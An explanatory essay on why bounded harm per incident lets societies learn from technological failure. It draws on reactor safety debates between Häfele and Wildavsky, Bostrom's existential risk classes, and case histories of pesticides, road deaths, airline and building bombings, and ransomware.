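# Bounded harm per incident as a condition for learning from technological failure

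## What does it mean for harm to be bounded per incident?

Harm is bounded per incident when no single failure of a technology can do more damage than the society concerned can survive and recover from. An incident here is one event with a common cause, however many people it hurts, so a motorway pile-up is one incident, and so is a leak that poisons a city. The condition matters because people have made many technologies safer by trial and error, which means using a thing, noticing what goes wrong, finding the cause and correcting it before the next use. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) traces this preference for small, correctable steps to Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom, among others.

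### The cycle of learning from failure

Trial and error has six steps: use, failure, detection, finding the cause, correction and renewed use. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, includes all six in one of its oldest cases. Growers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Orchardists doubted the beekeepers at first, but they needed the bees for pollination, so entomologists put netting around a tree and its bees, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying. The orchardists quickly followed this advice and continued to use the pesticides. The process took about twenty years.

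A very large failure damages some steps more than others. Detection usually holds up, because a catastrophe is hard to miss. Finding the cause is harder. The entomologists had other trees and bees to study, but nobody can practically run a controlled study of a full-scale reactor accident, as Morone and Woodhouse point out, and a trial that covers the whole globe leaves no untouched part for comparison. The failure may also destroy the records and kill the people who could have read them. Correction takes money, working institutions and somebody with the authority to give orders, and a big enough disaster uses these up. Renewed use requires survivors who still want to use the technology.

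The cycle can also break without any large failure, so bounded harm makes learning possible but doesn't guarantee it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper on AI, argues that safety-critical fields stay safe by keeping open the pathways for reporting, contesting, learning and recovery, not by eliminating mistakes. On this view, the most serious AI failure might be a slow loss of those pathways, with no single bad output to point to. The paper doesn't measure this, but its argument fits the bee case. If nobody had listened to the beekeepers, the harm in each orchard would have stayed just as small and the growers would have learned nothing.

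### Ceilings, tails and the end of the learner

Whether one incident can cause very large harm depends on the technology. The four cases to distinguish are a physical ceiling on harm, a thin-tailed distribution of harm, a heavy-tailed distribution, and a loss that destroys whoever would have learned from it.

The harm from a single car crash is physically limited to the people in the vehicles and close by, so even the unluckiest two-car collision could not kill a million people. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the US road-safety agency's yearly count, reports about 6.18 million police-reported crashes in the US in 2024. Of these, 36,297 were fatal, and they killed 39,254 people, or about 1.08 per fatal crash.

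Engineers can also build in a limit on harm, but it holds only up to the size they designed it for. In the late 1940s scientists at a General Electric laboratory near Schenectady, New York, proposed enclosing an experimental reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere, and containment became a major safety component of American civilian reactors. The designers expected errors and tried to make reactors that could tolerate them. But the largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, and in 1966 alone utilities ordered twenty-one that were six times as powerful. Although the design was much the same, if the core of one of these larger reactors melted, it might go through the floor of the containment building. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, concluded that it could no longer rely on containment to limit the harm, and from 1967 it emphasized preventing the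 release.

People can also rely on a limit to harm only if they know about it. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) still counts the test as the first man-made risk to the whole human species, because people had to decide based on what they knew at the time.

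If harm per incident has no ceiling, whether it is bounded in practice depends on how fast the probability of an incident falls as its size increases. With a thin tail, the probability falls so fast that extreme incidents almost never happen. Under an exponential distribution, for example, about two incidents in a billion exceed twenty times the average loss. With a heavy tail, very large incidents are rare but common enough to make up much of the total loss. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 (a smaller exponent means a heavier tail), about one incident in 465 exceeds twenty times the average. A thin tail can therefore serve as a bound in practice, but a heavy tail cannot unless something limits the size of incidents.

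The fourth case concerns the learner's own limits as much as the shape of any curve. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies algorithms that learn by trying actions and observing the rewards. Many of them explore optimistically, assuming that later gains will make up for early mistakes. The assumption fails when a mistake is irreparable. Plaut instead lets the algorithm abstain, so that it learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which is roughly in situations fairly similar to those it already knows. As a result, it learns nothing about situations further from those.

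### Survivable for whom?

One of Plaut's examples is a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely later. This is true for the passenger, but incomplete for the company that built the car, which can learn from the logs, change the software and send the rest of the fleet back onto the road. A claim that a loss is "survivable" therefore needs to specify who survives it.

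Bostrom classifies risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly the risk would affect each member of the group. He calls a risk endurable if the group can recover from it or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it either annihilates the group or cripples it irreversibly.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
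| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The last cell holds outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so it includes some outcomes short of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, likewise notes that the category includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Endurable risks can still be terrible. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable global risks, though he grants that either could be terminal for persecuted groups.

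Bostrom's middle row has to hold firms, industries and states, which do not fail together or in order of size. The Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 gave Pennsylvania residents within fifty miles an average dose below 1 percent of what they receive from natural background radiation in a year. Morone and Woodhouse equate it with a car accident in terms of safety, but it was a financial disaster for the utility that owned the plant. The American apple export trade came close to a similar disaster in the 1920s, when a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples. British newspapers ran nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons, and the government threatened to embargo all American produce. The industry survived to correct the fault. The apple shippers' association responded by limiting arsenic on exported fruit, and growers gradually improved their washing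 for the home market as well.

Bostrom lists Chernobyl and Bhopal, the 1984 pesticide leak in India that killed several thousand people, among the hazards that people have learned to manage by trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse hold that regulators cannot handle nuclear power that way, because one accident could be so severe. Both can be right, because a state and humanity as a whole are in different positions. A national regulator is responsible for the people downwind and cannot accept harm to them as a way of learning. Humanity as a whole survived Chernobyl and could study it. In general, someone can learn from a loss as long as a wider group survives it with its records and institutions intact. A manufacturer can learn from a passenger's death, other firms from a bankruptcy, and other countries from a national disaster. There is no group wider than humanity, which is why Bostrom writes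 of existential risks that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors".

### What size is not

People often confuse the size of an incident with other properties that make learning harder, such as irreversibility. Every road death is irreversible, yet trial and error still works in road safety. A recession can harm a country far more than any crash, but the country recovers. Irreversibility makes a failed trial worse, whatever its size. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation, describes a trade-off between learning about a technology by using it, which is risky because nobody can take the technology back, and learning by waiting, which people dislike because they are impatient. The paper proposes a speed limit on deployment that adapts as society learns more.

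An incident can affect many people at once and still be small. Three Mile Island exposed a large population but did very little harm to each person. Harming many people at once does cause other problems, however. Van de Poel distinguishes individual risks, such as those of nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective ones, such as a nuclear meltdown or an explosion in a chemical plant. People can't individually decline the risk of a meltdown as they can decline sunscreen, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. An event that harms everyone also leaves investigators with no unharmed group to compare with the victims.

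Delay is the property of harm that people most easily confuse with size. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. No single spraying was a catastrophe, but delay lets small harms pile up before the first correction and lets a society build itself around the faulty product. When the US Congress was writing its 1976 toxic-chemicals law, a Senate committee noted that about 1 percent of national product was already tied up with vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, which made action far harder than it would have been at the start. Van de Poel describes the general problem, which David Collingridge called the control dilemma: while a technology is still easy to change, its effects are uncertain, and by the time they are clear it is hard to change. Some effects of a technology can be clear while others remain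 uncertain. Nuclear energy has more than fifty years of operating experience, but almost none of it bears on storing waste for up to 10,000 years.

Delay also makes it harder to define an incident. Millions of spray cans and refrigerators released fluorocarbons into the one ozone layer that everybody shares. Each release was trivial, so the harm per incident is tiny if every release counts as an incident. For judging whether people could learn from the failure, the useful approach is to count the damage to the whole layer as one global incident, because no part of the world could have lost its ozone first and warned the rest.

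### A bound on each incident does not bound the total

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's latest count, *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). That is more than three thousand a day, so within a day or two the roads kill on the scale of Bhopal. Deaths per head of population have fallen by 21 percent since 2011. The number of deaths fell by 9 percent, according to *WHO new data* from the road-safety charity iRAP, while the world added more than a billion vehicles. Small incidents in large numbers do enormous harm, but unlike rare large ones, they provide a steady supply of cases to learn from.

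Suppose that technology A has 1,000 incidents a year, each costing 1 unit. Technology B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single incident costing 1,000,000 units, and otherwise causes no harm. The expected yearly loss is the same:

- A: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units
- B: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units

After ten years, A has produced about 10,000 cases to study. The chance that B has produced none is 0.999^10, or about 99 percent. It would take about 693 years for the chance of at least one incident from B to reach one half.

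This affects what anyone can learn from the record. If A's incidents are independent, their number varies by chance by about 32 from year to year, so a repair that prevents one incident in ten shows up within a year. If engineers halve the risk of B, the chance of a century without an incident rises only from 90 to 95 percent, and nobody alive will learn from the record whether the repair worked. The record also doesn't show how dangerous B was to begin with. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 10, a hundred times worse than supposed, ten years would still pass without an incident about a third of the time. B's feedback is extremely sparse, and *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* names sparse, delayed, uncertain and incomplete feedback as what undermines collective learning by small steps.

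The example is simplified. Many of A's 10,000 cases will repeat one another, and real technologies of type B usually produce minor faults and close calls that provide some information. The example also leaves out the wealth of the society that bears the loss. A society with 100 million units of wealth loses 1 percent of it in B's one incident, pays for the repairs and has a first case to investigate. A society with 800,000 units loses everything in that incident, even though its calculated expected yearly loss is the same.

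## Why did some thinkers hold that certain technologies cannot be learned by trial and error?

In the early 1970s, nuclear power stations were the best-known civilian technology whose incidents might be rare and very large. Wolf Häfele, a German physicist who had led his country's fast-breeder reactor programme, had spent years promoting nuclear power, and the strength of public opposition surprised him. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, Häfele (1973) asked why supporters and opponents could not settle their dispute. Engineers had made other machines safe by building them, watching them fail and building better ones, and he concluded that they could not make reactors safe this way.

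### Häfele's argument about reactors

Any safety device can fail, and engineers can estimate how often. If the estimated failure rate is too high, they add backups. With enough backups, they can make the probability that everything fails at once as small as they like, but never zero. Häfele calls what remains the residual risk.

He explains why some risk always remains by separating the laws of nature from the particular circumstances in which they operate. Physicists know the law that governs a falling apple, but to predict how one apple will fall from one tree, they also need its position and momentum at a given moment, which they must measure. Engineers understand the physics of a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor, but they cannot measure everything about one rod in one reactor at a given time. Research can in principle fill the gaps in our knowledge of the laws,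 but our knowledge of the circumstances is never complete.

Engineers have traditionally dealt with unknown circumstances by trial and error. Häfele rules this out for reactor safety as a whole because the consequences of an error would reach too far. He writes that "every country is too small for that," and that eventually the globe is too small as well.

Reactor engineers try to get round the difficulty by testing separately whether the pressure vessel (the steel container around the core) stays intact, whether the control rods move and whether the pumps run. But to infer from these tests that the whole plant is safe, they must already have an idea of how the parts will affect one another, and joining the parts brings in circumstances that no separate test covered. So engineers want to test larger and larger assemblies. A test of a complete plant would include all the circumstances in that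 plant on that day, but a good result would show only that one device had worked once in one place. Häfele recalls that critics of the Borax experiments, in which American engineers deliberately provoked power surges in small reactors in the Idaho desert, objected that almost nothing general would follow from such a test. Separate tests can thus teach engineers something general about parts, but neither these nor a test of a complete plant can give them the general knowledge about whole plants that they need.

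Häfele coined the word "hypotheticality", modeled on "criticality", for having to argue about risks that experience cannot settle. He thinks arguments about anything below the level of the residual risk must stay inconclusive, and that this explains some of the strange, unreal quality of the public debate.

His simplest example is about low doses of radiation. Two critics of nuclear power, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, asked what would happen if all 200 million Americans received the legal limit of the time, 170 millirem (0.17 rem) a year. In Häfele's version of the sum, one rem causes 120 cancers per million people:

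- At the legal limit: 0.17 × 200 × 120 ≈ 4,000 extra cancers
- At the 5 millirem that plants kept to in practice: 0.005 × 200 × 120 = 120 extra cancers

The evidence for the rate of 120 came from doses of about 50 rem, ten thousand times higher than 5 millirem. Americans already had about 300,000 cancers a year, so nobody could have detected another 120 to check the calculation.

Häfele still thought that many opponents of nuclear power were wrong, and that its practically endless supply of energy might justify the risk if the alternatives did worse on the same scale. In place of trial and error, he proposed comparing its risks with those people already live with, which he called "embedding". Natural radiation, for example, averaged 120 millirem a year, compared with 5 from a power plant. He also proposed formal debate. In American licensing hearings, reactor designers had to answer their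 opponents by a deadline, in several rounds, and Häfele had found as a designer that private consultation with licensing officials did not force the same hard thinking. On his account, repeated debate can take the place of trial and error. It is only a partial substitute, because opponents can raise only the dangers that somebody has imagined.

### Wildavsky's reply

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that banning learning from error would make people less safe. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" when the Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979. He opened a letter defending the article, dated 1 April, by asking whether the accident had refuted it. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he answered that it had not, because "without error there is no learning". He developed the argument in a book, *Searching for Safety*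 (1988).

His case starts from the fact that nobody can foresee every danger. If a rule forbids each new technology until it is shown to be harmless, its developers must rule out an endless list of hypothetical accidents. He says the steam engine would never have passed. Such a rule also stops people from improving what they already have. First models are rarely reliable. Later ones get safer because people have used the early ones and found the faults, so a society that allows fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected.

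Meanwhile people go on living with the old dangers. Walter Olson, in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book for the magazine *Reason*, argues that people burn more coal and wood if regulators block nuclear power, and that more people drive between cities if needless precautions make plane tickets more expensive. Precautions also cost money, and richer people tend to be healthier. Both Olson and an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky for Econlib cite an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace.

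Wildavsky argues that precautions can make the rare large failure worse. Costly precautions drive out small producers, leaving a few large organisations that all respond to danger in the same way. Their common response is likely to be wrong when something unexpected happens, and they have already spent on prevention the resources they would need for recovery. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by the sociologist Short (1990), quotes the general principle from Wildavsky's book that if the parts of a system never face risks, "the whole will become unable to adapt to new dangers".

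Wildavsky calls the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it resilience, and contrasts it with anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance. He never recommended resilience alone. In the 1979 letter he grants that relying only on resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and he would guard in advance against the most likely and most dangerous evils. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's summary of the 1988 book, Wildavsky also agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

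Wildavsky and Häfele therefore disagree about when the exception applies. According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and otherwise leans towards resilience. His test depends mainly on knowledge, while Häfele's depends on the size of the consequences, so they conflict over a technology that is poorly understood and could do enormous damage. Martin Katzman (1988), reviewing Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, thought that anticipation is worthwhile for familiar technologies without catastrophic consequences and that general emergency capacity may be a better use of resources for unfamiliar ones. That leaves open what to do about an unfamiliar technology whose first serious failure might exceed any emergency capacity.

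Part of the answer lies in Wildavsky's own method, which calls for sampling the unknown "in small doses". This works for a new drug or crop, but not if the smallest useful dose is already large, as Häfele thought it was for a power reactor.

Because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, Wildavsky infers that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that scientists discovered many of these "new" hazards by careful monitoring, and that governments that acted in advance deserve some of the credit for better health. The inference is also weak because a society that has grown safer has, by definition, not yet suffered an unsurvivable loss, so its record is little evidence of how likely one is. Short also objects that adding up benefits and harms ignores who bears them, and that people who suffer from somebody else's errors may not care that the lessons help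 others.

### What regulators did instead

Morone and Woodhouse studied what American regulators had done. They list four features that make trial and error a poor way to handle some environmental hazards, and only the first concerns the size of a single incident. A trial may cover a very large area, even the whole globe. Its effects may be irreversible, as when a polluted aquifer takes centuries to recover. Evidence of error may arrive decades late. And there may be too many hazards to watch, since American firms were using more than sixty thousand chemicals.

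By 1988 none of the predicted catastrophes had happened in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse had started from the common view that the government had handled the risks badly, but they found a more sensible process than they expected. Regulators limited the damage from possible catastrophes, leaned towards caution when uncertain, tested before use, set priorities among hazards and learned from experience.

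People learned surprisingly well from experience with pesticides. By the 1920s arsenic sprays had raised the arsenic in some orchard soils to 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep new trees alive. The damage encouraged research into substitutes. By the mid-1970s more than three hundred species of insects and related pests had become resistant to at least one pesticide, and scientists responded by working out how resistance develops. In the 1980s the expected daily intake of malathion, a newer pesticide, was below 1 percent of the accepted limit.

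Pesticides use only about six hundred chemicals. For the rest, Congress turned to advance testing in 1976, requiring manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least ninety days before producing a new chemical and letting the agency demand tests. Manufacturers sent in 1,248 notices in 1984, and the agency had rejected fewer than 0.4 percent outright. Morone and Woodhouse suggest that manufacturers may have held back their riskier products, that there may have been fewer dangerous chemicals than people feared, or that the screening may have missed some. For chemicals already in use, a committee of federal agencies had considered nearly four thousand by 1986, reviewed about five hundred in detail and named just over a hundred chemicals or groups of chemicals for priority testing. Since cancers can take twenty to thirty years to appear, it was too early to judge the results.

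Reactor regulators relied on both limiting damage and preventing accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission first limited damage through distance, building most of its early reactors in the Idaho desert. Submarine crews could not get away from their reactors, and submarines had no room for a containment building, so their engineers concentrated on preventing accidents, with wide safety margins and duplicates of every safety function. By the late 1950s civilian plants had to have containment as well as these preventive measures, and their designers had to show that the containment would withstand the "maximum credible accident". The commission excluded some accidents, such as a burst pressure vessel, as not credible. Experience with full-size reactors could not have confirmed that judgement, so it belongs to what Häfele called the hypothetical domain.

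The clearest success Morone and Woodhouse describe is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health set rules that required stricter containment for more worrying experiments, and relaxed them as results came in. Researchers could start with very small doses, and they carried out thousands of experiments without any known harm to health. By the end of the decade the fears had almost gone.

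This evidence is stronger for recombinant DNA than for reactors. Thousands of harmless experiments are a large sample of the work that people feared. A few decades without a reactor catastrophe are compatible with a wide range of accident rates, for the same reason that technology B in the earlier example usually shows a clean record. Morone and Woodhouse themselves mention luck and delayed effects as possible explanations of the American record.

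Some organisations come close to the trial without error that Wildavsky thought impossible. In their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and American aircraft carriers. The people running them regard their worst failures as too harmful to learn from, so they aim to avoid errors altogether. They train constantly, duplicate important jobs, reward people for reporting mistakes and let whoever knows most take charge when the work speeds up. These practices show that an organisation can run a dangerous system with very few serious failures, but not that it could have started that way. American air traffic control, for instance, took much of its modern form after mid-air collisions such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956, which killed 128 people.

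The philosopher Ibo van de Poel takes a position between Häfele and Wildavsky. He treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society and asks when such an experiment is responsible. Among his conditions are that people contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, increase the scale gradually, avoid locking themselves in and remain able to stop. These conditions amount to a plan for keeping harm bounded while people learn. American utilities violated the condition about scale when they ordered reactors in the 1960s.

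Scaling up gradually helps only if the small version has the same dangers as the large one. Years of running small reactors would not have revealed that a melted core could breach the containment of a large one. Häfele saw the same problem with testing parts, and slower growth reduces it but does not remove it.

### Bostrom on errors that nobody survives

Bostrom makes the most general argument against trial and error. He says the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable for existential risks. People would instead need to foresee new kinds of threat, act before any disaster and accept the moral and economic burdens of acting. He adds that institutions, moral norms and even fear developed through experience with smaller hazards, so people may not take an unprecedented threat seriously enough.

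Bostrom's conclusion that existential risks cannot be managed by trial and error follows almost from their definition, but the definition doesn't settle which technologies can cause an existential disaster. He excludes nuclear reactors, which he says have "a zero chance of destroying the whole planet", but worries about nuclear weapons. He also notes that milder versions of a disaster can help to measure the risk of the worst one, as small meteor impacts do for large ones, but that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

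Wildavsky would reply that someone can imagine an existential disaster for almost any technology, so a rule against all such possibilities would block nearly all of them. Anyone applying Bostrom's argument to a technology therefore has to show separately that the disaster is a real possibility.

### Does the accident record refute Häfele?

Severe reactor accidents have happened since Häfele wrote. Part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, about thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and the Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Some of these accidents did heavy damage, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan were each large enough to survive and learn from them, as was the world as a whole. Engineers in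 those countries and elsewhere studied the accidents and changed their plants.

Häfele was therefore wrong to call trial and error impossible for reactors. The accidents that showed this do not refute his separate claim that it is unacceptable. No government chose the accidents as a way of learning, and the people who lost their homes had not agreed to be harmed so that others could learn.

The accidents also began as one would expect from his account of combined parts. Morone and Woodhouse attribute Three Mile Island to a combination of faults in management, maintenance, operation and design. The Chernobyl explosion happened during a test of how the turbine, the pumps and the reactor worked together after a loss of power. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled both the backup generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Short quotes Wildavsky's own condition that backups help only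 if they fail independently of what they back up.

None of the three accidents shows how large the worst one could be. In March 2011 Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, prepared a worst-case scenario for the government in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave or wanted to. Japan would probably have survived as a state, but with far less capacity to investigate and rebuild. The evidence better supports the view that Häfele overestimated how bad a typical severe accident would be than the view that he was wrong about every possible one.

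How much engineers can learn from the accident record also depends on how safe reactors are. Häfele considered failure rates from one in a thousand to one in ten million per plant per year. With 400 reactors in the world, the highest rate would produce a failure every two and a half years, often enough to learn from, while the lowest would produce one every 25,000 years. The three accidents since 1979, in somewhat under 20,000 reactor-years, suggest a rate of about one in 6,000. That was enough experience to show that the most optimistic rates had not held for the world's reactors as a whole. If engineers now cut the rate to one in a million, nobody will be able to confirm it from the accident record for centuries.

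## How did societies learn from road deaths, bombings and ransomware?

Reactor engineers have had three severe accidents to study since 1979, while American road engineers have tens of thousands of fatal crashes every year. Bombings and ransomware attacks (in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays) also recur. A country can survive any one of these failures, so trial and error should work here if it works anywhere. It has worked well on the roads, more slowly against bombers and only partly against ransomware.

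### Road deaths

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists the number of deaths for each year. The 2025 row below takes its rate from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) and its death count from *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
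|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1975 | 45,500 | 3.43 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

At the 1966 death rate per mile driven, about 181,000 Americans would have died on the roads in 2024, but the actual number was 39,254. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest official rate, 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026. The rate was 1.05 for the first half of 2025 and 1.10 for the full year, so the full-year rate for 2026 may well be higher than 1.02.

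The road death rate had already fallen by 80 percent between 1921 and 1961, before the federal government regulated the design of cars. States licensed drivers, cities put up traffic lights, and manufacturers fitted better brakes and tyres. But between 1961 and 1966 the number of deaths rose by 40 percent, faster than traffic.

Most safety campaigns of the time blamed drivers. A smaller group of doctors and engineers asked instead why some people survived crashes that killed others. Hugh DeHaven, who had lived through an aeroplane collision in the First World War, studied people who had survived falls from great heights and concluded that what they landed on mattered as much as how far they fell. Researchers at Cornell University applied the idea to cars in the 1950s and found that steering columns and dashboards were killing people. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any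 Speed*, which accused manufacturers of ignoring such hazards. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Crashes had supplied the evidence for years, but Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act only after this scandal, in September 1966.

The road death rate fell by 24 percent in the fifteen years before the law and by 42 percent in the fifteen years after it. The law doesn't account for all of the difference. The 1973 oil crisis and the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit that followed contributed to a drop of about 9,000 deaths in 1974. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled the benefit. Few researchers now accept that it cancelled the whole benefit, but nobody can settle the question from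 the national totals, because too many things changed at once.

The national crash database, which the US Department of Transportation began in 1975, made better comparisons possible. It is a census of fatal crashes, and according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from a research institute that insurers fund, it covers the type of crash, vehicle and road and the characteristics of the driver. Leonard Evans, a physicist at General Motors, used it in the 1980s to measure how well seat belts work. Belted people might simply be more careful drivers who have milder crashes, so comparing belted with unbelted drivers is misleading. Evans compared two people in the same car instead. With invented numbers, the method goes like this:

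- In cars where neither front occupant wore a belt, 1,000 drivers and 1,000 passengers died, a ratio of 1.
- In cars where only the driver wore a belt, 550 drivers and 1,000 passengers died, a ratio of 0.55.

The passengers were unbelted in both groups, so their deaths measure how severe the crashes were. The belt therefore cut the driver's risk of death by 45 percent, about what federal researchers estimate for real cars. The method only works with a large number of fatal crashes in which one person wore a belt and the other did not, so a country with a hundred road deaths a year could not have used it.

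Seat belts were known to save lives long before most drivers wore them. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, and American cars had to have front belts from the 1968 model year. In 1974 regulators required new cars not to start until the people in front buckled up, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within the year. In the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore a belt. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them in 1984, and about nine in ten people in front seats wear them now.

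Airbags took even longer to become standard. General Motors sold some cars with them in the mid-1970s. In 1981 regulators withdrew a rule that would have spread them, and the Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal in 1983, but airbags became mandatory in all new cars only from the 1998 model year. Between 1990 and 2008, airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Investigators could identify the cause because it was so odd for people to die in crashes that should have been minor. Regulators let manufacturers weaken the bags in 1997, and nearly all of the deaths were in cars built before 1998.

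Progress has slowed again since. The rate in 2025 was the same as in 2011.

### Bombings

The harm from one conventional bomb has a physical limit. By a standard rule in blast engineering, the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive. Using eight times as much explosive therefore doubles the distance and quadruples the area. The attacker also has to buy, hide and move the explosive, and a truck can carry only a limited amount.

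Attackers can do much more harm by putting a bomb where many lives depend on one structure. Less than half a kilogram of plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 and killed 270 people. Protecting the structure or keeping the bomb out of it has therefore often been the best way to limit the harm.

The Lockerbie bombing of Pan Am 103 was the second disaster caused by a bomb in the suitcase of a passenger who was not on the plane. In June 1985 a man checked in a suitcase at Vancouver and never boarded. Airline staff transferred it to Air India flight 182, and the bomb inside killed all 329 people on board. The lesson was easy to see, and within six months the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, adopted a rule that airlines should not carry an absent passenger's bag unless it has been screened in another way. When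 Pan Am 103 was bombed three years later, the airline's staff at Frankfurt had been X-raying such bags instead of matching them to passengers, and an X-ray operator could easily miss a small amount of plastic explosive inside a radio.

After Lockerbie, European airports gradually moved to screening all hold baggage. The United States tightened its rules for international flights in 1990, but airlines objected that matching bags to passengers on domestic flights would cause delays. Congress required explosives screening for every checked bag only after the attacks of September 2001, with a deadline at the end of 2002, more than seventeen years after the bombing of Air India 182. Bag matching would not have stopped the 2001 hijackers, since it only works against a bomber who wants to survive.

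The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 led to two corrections that went very differently. A truck carrying more than two tonnes of explosive, made mostly from ammonium nitrate fertilizer, blew up outside a federal office building and killed 168 people. A row of widely spaced columns at street level held up a large beam that carried the floors above. The blast destroyed one column directly, its neighbours failed, and about half of the building came down. Epidemiologists found that 87 percent of the people in the collapsed part died, compared with 5 percent elsewhere in the building. The collapse had killed most of the victims, and engineers already knew how to reduce this kind of collapse from reinforcing concrete in earthquake zones.

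The Justice Department finished a security review of federal buildings ten weeks after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and in 2000 the agency that manages them issued guidelines for preventing the kind of collapse the bomb caused. Controlling the explosive ingredients was much harder because farmers and mining companies use ammonium nitrate in large quantities. Congress did not pass a law to regulate its sale until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a detailed rule in 2011 and had still not put one into force more than a decade later. The building guidelines applied to a single landlord, the government, whereas the fertilizer rule would have imposed costs on thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

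Investigators worked out what had happened in each of these attacks by studying that attack alone. They rebuilt the section of the Pan Am fuselage around the explosion and traced the bomb to one suitcase. But airliner bombings, like the incidents of technology B in the earlier example, were too rare for anyone to tell whether the corrections worked.

### Ransomware

In a typical ransomware attack, a gang gets into an organisation's network, copies its data, encrypts the files and demands payment in cryptocurrency. The harm falls mainly on that organisation and the people who depend on it. Most gangs want a victim who can pay, so they have little reason to cause widespread damage at once. However, NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that looked like ransomware, spread far beyond its intended victims.

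Victims learned first to keep backups that an intruder could not reach. Around 2020 and 2021, after heavy claims, insurers raised their prices and began to ask customers for offline backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) before selling them cover. The gangs also learned, and from late 2019 they stole data before encrypting it, because backups don't protect against the threat to publish it. Some now skip the encryption. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes one gang that had largely stopped encrypting. Coveware, a firm that handles ransom cases, also reports that nearly 80 percent of the incidents it worked on in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The gang's leaked chat logs identified several victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret.

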